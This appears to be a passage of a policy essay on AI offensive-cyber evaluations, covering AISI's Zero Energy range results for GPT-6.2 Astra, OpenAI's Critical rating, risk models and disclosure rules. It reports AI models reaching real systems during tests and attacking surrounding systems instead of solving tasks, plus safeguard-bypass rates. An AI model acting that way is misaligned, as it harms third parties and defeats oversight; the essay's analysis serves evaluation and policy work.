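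AISI also describes the result as evidence of rapid progress since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The trend is probably real, but Zero Energy measures only part of it. No model from April has attempted the new range, and AISI can't say exactly how much harder it is than The Last Ones. The results directly compare only GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and the two Astra models that followed.

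### How the caveats got lost

The two-sentence abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test and explains that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. It doesn't mention that the test had no defenders or that the models had a head start, so a reader who stopped there would miss two of the most important conditions.

The NCSC responded the same day. The title of its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), sounds more certain than the text. According to a technology site's summary, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wrote that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It thought it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly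 those that don't meet government security standards. It also expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks.

The NCSC's main advice was to remove systems from the internet where possible and to fix the rest within hours. Zero Energy gives little support for putting internet-facing systems first, because the models started with access to the internal network. The advice, which the NCSC acknowledged was not new, is still sensible. The NCSC has other grounds for it, including the attacks it sees in practice.

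The agency also predicted that freely downloadable models would reach a comparable level during 2027, since AISI's work suggests that they trail the leading models by four to six months. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's abilities on 1 September, so a downloadable equivalent would arrive between January and March if that lag held. But the lag depends on the test, so "during 2027" is a better forecast than a particular month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts about three months after Mythos Preview first did, yet it could not exploit any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code.

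News headlines left out more context. The headlines by Constantin and Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, both gave the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The headlines by Kovacs and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, avoided this mistake. None of the four headlines mentioned the safeguards, the missing defenders or the foothold, although Constantin put "safeguards off" in the line below the headline.

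Some coverage also compared the model's five hours with the five months people had spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, those months went into building the network. AISI did not report how long human experts would need to attack it.

A headline can't include every test condition. The most important one for the public is whether safeguards were on, because that determines whether any customer could do this today. "With safeguards off, OpenAI model takes over simulated company network" fits in the same space as Shanklin's headline and would have misled fewer readers.

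### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI uses test results to decide how carefully to handle its own models. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- With no human help, it can discover unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems that society depends on, and build working exploits for them.
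- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached this level, the first model to do so. It had meanwhile delayed parts of the release, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

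The benchmark scores, including a perfect result on ExploitBench, were only part of the evidence. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

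These results are impressive, but they only partly fit the first condition. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, while the condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI did not name them or say how often Astra failed. It also did not explain what the experts contributed, which matters because the condition excludes human intervention. OpenAI's summary makes the weaker claim that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which could also be true of a model that needs a hint every few hours.

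The outside evaluator Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, and it succeeded only against targets that were not fully hardened. OpenAI and Irregular may simply have used "hardened" differently. A threshold that depends on this word needs a definition of it, such as a list of the defences that must be switched on.

Zero Energy later provided evidence for the second condition, and AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The models had a broad goal and found their own route through a network with serious defences. Whether a network that accidentally gave them a head start counts as a hardened target is debatable.

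The evidence is easier to accept given the purpose of the rating. If OpenAI was wrong to rate Astra as Critical, the company lost some weeks and some customers had to wait. A rating that was too low might have given attackers a powerful tool before anyone had strengthened the safeguards. "We cannot rule it out" was therefore a good enough reason to add protections in August, but not to tell the public that Astra could break into most well-protected systems.

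The same result can also mean different things under different companies' policies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compared the thresholds in use by January 2026:

| Company | What its threshold asks, in part | What Zero Energy shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Can the model carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal? | Good evidence, apart from the head start |
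| Meta | Can it take over a company-sized, well-protected network quickly, or for much less than criminals charge? | Partial evidence, since the network was smaller than most |
| Magic | Does it cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold? | Little, since AISI reported no human cost to compare with |
| Google | Does it help enough with major attacks to add severe expected harm? | Little, since the test did not measure harm |

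Google's threshold comes closest to the question that policymakers care about, but no hacking test can answer it alone.

### Between capability and harm

A model's ability harms someone only after several other things happen. First, an attacker must get access to the model. OpenAI gives a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, but this limit won't last if downloadable models catch up. Attackers can also buy access from illegal resellers.

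Attackers then have to get past the model's safeguards, if it has any. In OpenAI's tests of known types of bypass, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one successful bypass after about eight attempts, but the attempts are not independent, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk. A complete attack also needs help with many steps, so one successful bypass may not be enough.

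The attacker also needs skill and a reason to attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. Many people who could cause great damage choose not to. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, thinks fear of American retaliation will probably keep hackers from shutting down power supplies. This fear should deter governments more than it deters criminals whom the United States can't easily identify.

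Defenders may still stop the attack or limit the damage, and they can use AI too. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a warning by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers. An attacker can let a model experiment on someone else's network, whereas a hospital has to be sure that an automatic repair won't shut down its own machines.

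Finally, the harm depends on the target. A break-in that loses a small shop a day's sales might halt a hospital's operations for several days.

This sequence assumes that a person wants to do harm. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while companies were testing the models, mostly by simple means such as using exposed passwords. In such cases, attackers' motives are irrelevant and the developer's own controls matter most. OpenAI therefore tested whether its models would attack the systems around a task instead of solving it. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

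### The case against relying on capability tests

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers often present success on a hacking test as direct evidence of risk. A proper risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how often it will happen and how bad it will be. A benchmark identifies a possible misuse and helps estimate how often it will happen, but reveals little about how bad it will be.

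They suggested that attackers might adopt an AI tool because it could cut their costs, let them attack more targets at once, require less skill, or help them avoid detection. The harm would then depend on who adopted the tool, whether it made new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people could attack.

Their main example was phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people. Researchers had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Another organisation's count fell suddenly that year, after a service that gave away web addresses shut down. Writing the emails had probably not been the attackers' main difficulty.

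Researchers may even have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how well a model writes would not measure what these scammers need.

The paper's evidence about real attacks is now out of date. *Toward Risk Thresholds* describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in 2025. In a later espionage campaign, a group backed by the Chinese state had AI carry out most of the practical work. But the main argument, that a model may become much better at something that was never holding attackers back, holds up well.

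Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) tries to identify what holds attackers back. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They worked out typical sequences of attack steps, looked for the steps that require the most resources from human attackers, and designed 50 challenges to test models on different stages of an attack.

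Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $5,000 is for writing phishing emails, $60,000 for developing an exploit and $35,000 for moving through the victim's network. A model that cuts the cost of the emails by 90% saves the attacker $4,500. A model that halves the cost of the exploit saves $30,000. The second model would do more to make the attack affordable, even though the first model's result would look better on a benchmark.

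This approach needs good estimates of what each step costs without AI. It is also less useful for predicting attacks that nobody has tried because they were too expensive.

### Putting numbers on the steps

*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes using Bayesian networks to combine test results with other evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows show how the probability of each event depends on others. Analysts can enter a test score in one part and a report of real attacks in another, then recalculate the overall risk.

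The simplest version is a single chain of steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The example below uses invented numbers to estimate the chance that one criminal group uses a model like Astra to take over a well-protected company within a year.

| Step | Probability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group gets access to the model | 30% | Access rules, thefts, downloadable models |
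| It gets past the safeguards | 20% | Tests of attempts to bypass them |
| It has the skill and motive to gain a foothold in such a company | 20% | Police and intelligence reports |
| The model finds a way to take over the network | 90% | Tests such as Zero Energy |
| Defenders fail to stop it | 25% | Exercises with real security teams |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.27%. If there are 500 such groups, they would carry out about 1.4 successful attacks a year. At an average loss of $20 million per attack, the expected damage would be $27 million a year.

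Zero Energy helps estimate only the fourth number, and only for one network. If an older model had a 10% chance at that step, the move to Astra would multiply the risk by nine. If everyone could download an equally capable model without safeguards, the first two steps would become certain and the risk would rise about 17-fold. Because ability would not have improved, a policymaker who watched only test scores would miss this increase.

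The probabilities also affect each other, so analysts might need to model them as a network instead of a chain. A more capable model may work faster and leave defenders less time to respond. Its reputation may also persuade more groups to attempt attacks.

Some of these numbers are guesses. If the four probabilities other than the test result are each half their true value, the true risk is 16 times the estimate, so the $27 million figure is much less precise than it looks. The calculation is more useful for finding which uncertain step matters most and for showing people who disagree about the risk where they disagree.

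### A figure about ransomware

Even a careful calculation is only as good as the numbers that go into it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 attacks involving ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. It claimed that groups using AI were behind roughly 80% of those in 2024. MIT Sloan then wrote on its website that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI.

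The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose only one group uses AI. It carries out 800 of 1,000 attacks and uses a chatbot in one of them, to translate a ransom note. Groups that use AI are then responsible for 80% of attacks, but AI played a part in only one.

Even the first claim lacked support. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who follows many of these groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major one as using AI. MIT had withdrawn the paper by early November 2025.

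By then, the figure had been available for months under a famous university's name. A policy adviser who needed one number about AI and ransomware could easily have chosen it, because careful researchers had nothing as simple to offer. Someone who used it in a risk calculation would have concluded that nearly all ransomware criminals had already adopted AI and that restricting access to models was pointless.

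Similar figures can be accurate and still confuse readers. *Toward Risk Thresholds* cites Anthropic's finding that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations in the espionage campaign. That figure is a share of the work in one campaign, so it can't be compared with a share of all attacks.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Capability tests provide little evidence about harm, so policymakers might prefer to wait until they can see the harm itself. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but acting too early can lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

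The NCSC's statements in autumn 2026 show how late the data can arrive. On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) again reported that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and said it had begun in September.

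These statements may be compatible, since an AI-assisted attack doesn't have to exploit a newly discovered flaw. But if the later account is right, AI-assisted attacks had been increasing for some weeks before the agency announced the increase. Victims take time to notice a break-in, and investigators take longer to work out whether the attacker used AI. A government that waited for clear figures before starting a two-year programme to replace old systems would be very late.

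The same announcement also supports the critics of capability tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers used hacking frameworks originally built for authorised security testing, with cheap downloadable models or resold access. They did not need anything like Astra's ability to find a new route through a hardened network. A policy aimed only at the most capable models would have done little about these attacks.

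How much evidence a policymaker needs therefore depends on the measure. Installing fixes faster and removing old systems from the internet help against both cheap tools and Astra, so the NCSC could reasonably recommend both based on one imperfect test. Cutting off a model's users, as the US government's order did in June, also takes a tool away from defenders. Before doing that, a government should have evidence about the other steps too, especially about whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

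## Reporting standards and legal duties to disclose

Policymakers who want evidence about a new model's hacking ability usually start with the developer's own report, but no agreed standard sets out what it must contain. The most detailed standard for a similar purpose, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford University wrote it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

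### How STREAM scores a report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what the report must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attackers the test concerns, with a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation (drawing out what a model can do) | 3 | The exact model version, active safeguards, tools and scaffold |
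| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there was no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, and which results would have changed that conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For example, a report that gives a score of 47% with a 95% interval of 42% to 53% meets the minimum for uncertainty. It earns the full point if it also gives the number of runs. A report that gives the number of runs but no interval earns nothing, because the further requirements count only if the minimum is met.

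Graders apply the first five categories to each test separately and can apply the last one once to the whole report. They give no credit for information that appears only in other documents, such as the paper that introduced a benchmark. This rule is sensible because few readers will look up a second document to find out how a test worked.

STREAM measures only how well a report describes a test. A developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it fully and get a perfect score, though readers would at least be able to see the flaws.

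Developers can leave out dangerous details without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. In a sample question, they can black out the name of a virus as long as readers can still judge how hard the question is. Independent review would also work for exploits that use unpatched flaws. Readers would learn much more from the institute's statement if it had run the exploit instead of only reading about it.

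### Three model reports under the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, and the reports were among the most detailed available at the time.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. (The total is probably 23 instead of 28 because some criteria, such as those for human and automated grading, are alternatives.) No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

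The figure of 16 makes reporting look better than it was, because a criterion counted as met if any report met it for any test. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for a single test, even counting partial credit, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but 8 of 22 for another, so even one company's reporting was inconsistent.

Leaving out a test's limitations can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer per question. The test's developers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report mentioned the format but not that this format might be too easy to separate the two models.

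Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write STREAM, acknowledge that others might score the reports differently, although they gave the companies a chance to object. Their sample is small and dates from spring 2025, and they thought reports were becoming more detailed. The comparison covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so companies may report their hacking tests better or worse.

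### What an exploit test would need to add

STREAM's designers expected it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, but nobody seems to have published a cyber version by early December 2026. Much of it would carry over unchanged, including the requirements to report the model version, active safeguards, scaffold, tools, limits on time or tokens, and the rule for success. It also requires developers to state whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or another grader. That would be useful for exploit tests in which models judge their own work, because automated graders can favour models from their own family, as STREAM notes.

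STREAM's main gap for cyber evaluations is that it has no criteria for how the system under attack is defended or whether it can be fixed. It lacks them because a biology question has no defences and cannot be patched. The table lists what a cyber version would need to add.

| Missing item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Which of the target's defences were on | Only 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 ExploitGym exploits still worked with common defences on |
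| Whether the flaw had a fix, and since when | A model may have seen an old flaw in training, and a new one may be unsafe to describe |
| What access the model started with | Both Astra models began the Zero Energy test with a foothold inside the network |
| Whether people were defending the target | Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team |
| What the model had permission to attack, and whether it stayed within those limits | In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked systems outside the permitted area |

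The last item matters for safety as well as measurement, since AI models reached real companies' systems during tests in 2026. *StealthBench* (2026) describes ScopeJudge, a method for testing whether an AI judge can tell if a hacking agent stayed within its authorised scope. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* proposes that people who publish a scaffold also publish a safety review. The review would list the actions the scaffold should refuse and those it can't reliably refuse because models are unpredictable, and explain how others might misuse a modified version.

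Governments have not filled the gap either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers decide in advance what they want to measure and why, and record every change they make to prompts or grading. Both practices would help readers of a hacking report. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves out tests of agents that use tools on long tasks, which include most exploit tests.

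The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, discusses hacking tests in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It advises its members to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but it can't say which combination would be enough. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The Forum acknowledges that cyber ranges may lack human defenders and that companies use different scaffolds, which makes their results hard to compare.

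The report's incomplete list of cyber benchmarks includes nine that member companies had cited. Only two of the nine appeared in more than one company's documents, and one of those, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary programming. A policymaker comparing two companies' reports might therefore find no hacking test in common. The Forum does not propose rules for what companies should publish about these tests, although it has done so for biology.

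### Different details for different readers

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biology tests into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, models tested, a sample task, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, scaffolds and fine-tuning |
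| 3 | Those who have to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific ways to exploit a model, training data and private test sets |

The tier can depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need the details to check the claim and attackers gain little from them.

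This reasoning makes sense for biology, but it gives readers the least detail about the most alarming results. It can also give away what it is meant to hide, because if a company normally names the models it tested and suddenly stops, readers will suspect that one of them did something dangerous. Reports of alarming hacking results can still be specific. For Zero Energy, AISI published the number of successful runs, the costs and the main test conditions without explaining how the models broke in.

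The Frontier Model Forum's experts also disagreed about whether developers should describe scaffolds publicly. Many wanted this, but too few agreed, so scaffolds went into the second tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent improving a model's performance or the general kinds of tools it had. With only that information about a hacking test, readers couldn't tell how much of the score came from the scaffold.

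*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible, with exceptions, whereas the Forum's tiers widen access only when there is high confidence that sharing is safe. It recommends that evaluators explain at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. STREAM covers part of the conflict-of-interest disclosure by requiring developers to describe their role in creating a test. A fuller statement would have helped readers of ExploitBench, whose creators and Anthropic gave different accounts of who ran the Claude models.

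ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: data with dangerous contents, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators can withhold a dangerous dataset and instead publish how they made and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. ISED says they may also have to keep a large share of the questions private to prevent contamination. It suggests giving the private questions to impartial outside bodies, which could check whether a model does worse on them than on the public ones.

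### What the law lets developers redact

All of this guidance is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models also have legal duties in California and, from January 2027, in New York. In the European Union, they can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
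| What developers may redact | Trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | From public summaries, commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Must they explain redactions to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes | No |
| Who has the unredacted version? | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office |

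In California, all frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state whether outside evaluators took part. They can do this in an ordinary model report. The summary does not have to include the number of attempts, the scaffold or the target's defences, so a developer could comply and still mislead readers about what the model can do.

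The duty to explain redactions is useful. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers in New York will have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. For example, a developer might write that it cut two paragraphs about unfixed flaws to protect the software's users. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it would have changed their view of the model.

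Officials may not know either. New York's original bill would have let the state's attorney general see unredacted safety plans. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law requires developers to keep the unredacted information, which suggests that the office won't receive it automatically. This could change, because the office can make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits, which could have let independent auditors see the full documents routinely.

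California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if people are in immediate danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials can pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public has no right to see it under the state's public records law. The public might therefore not learn that a model had attacked another company's systems during a test, even if the attack met the legal definition of an incident and the developer had to report it to the state.

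The EU's approach gives the regulator more information and the public less. Companies that sign the Code must give the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the Code also sets standards for the tests. Developers must show that a result is sound, holds under real-world conditions and can be reproduced by others. For a hacking test, the requirement about real-world conditions should make developers explain which defences were on, although most readers will never see the explanation.

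American rules require developers to publish a model report when they release a model, but their staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, as OpenAI's had with Astra. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single format for the reports on internal use that the EU Code and two other sets of rules require.

### Who decides whether a result appears

None of these rules appears to require developers to publish every hacking test they run. A developer can usually choose which tests to run and which results to include. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

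Governments are also selective about what they disclose. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that governments, developers and outside evaluators may all decide not to share what they find. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Classified results can inform officials without helping attackers, but nobody outside government can check decisions based on them.

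Selective publication can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on ten independent hacking tests, and the new model is actually no better. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the developer published only that test, it would be reporting an improvement that didn't exist.

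Selective reporting can make a dangerous model look harmless. For example, a developer could publish a result like GPT-5.5's zero on ExploitGym with filters on, and leave out how many exploits the model wrote without them.

Registering tests in advance would make both kinds of selection easier to spot. The developer would record which models and tasks it will use, how many attempts it will make and which results it would consider alarming. It could publish this plan or give it to an outside body. If it registered 12 tests and reported nine, readers could ask about the other three. The developer would also find it harder to raise the threshold for concern after seeing the scores.

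STREAM encourages registration but doesn't require it. For full credit, a report must state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion and disclose whether the developer registered this in advance, even if it didn't. Developers whose plans name unfixed flaws could publish a hash of the plan and reveal the text later. Registration can't cover surprises, such as the two zero-days that Astra found during OpenAI's browser test, but a report can label such findings as unplanned.

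Registration still lets the developer withhold a bad result. Giving outside evaluators a right to publish would change that. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other evaluators. Developers can read its reports before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions affect its conclusions, which neither American law requires. It accepts payment from some companies, but never on terms that depend on the results.

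An evaluator of hacking capabilities could work on the same terms, as long as neither side published details of unfixed flaws. But the developer would still decide who gets early access, and might not give it again to an evaluator that published an embarrassing report. SecureBio also reports only overall scores so that developers can't tune their models to particular tasks, but this means readers can't see whether a few easy tasks account for most of the score.

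### Developers' reasons for discretion

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that attackers can learn from a report which models are both dangerous and poorly protected, and that some findings should stay secret until the developer has fixed the problem. These are strong reasons to withhold a working exploit or a way around safeguards, but weak reasons to withhold the number of attempts.

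Developers may also worry that published questions will end up in training data. Reed and colleagues agree that this is a reason to keep most of a test private, but say that publishing a single sample question carries much less risk. They also suggest that developers may hesitate to commit to fixed thresholds because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together. That is reasonable while the science is uncertain, but a developer could still register examples of worrying results without promising to follow them mechanically. ISED adds that rigid reporting rules can encourage companies to game them.

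Time also limits what companies report, because they often finish testing shortly before a release. STREAM is meant to add little work, and its sample answers meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. A developer that has tested carefully already has most of the information it needs.

Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason to assess. A company's methods for getting the best performance from a model may be valuable to competitors, but the company can also claim secrecy to hide a weak test or a bad result. STREAM cites the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. Outsiders can't tell whether an omission hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Someone independent has to read the full version to find out, and under the two American laws, that may not happen unless an official asks for that version.
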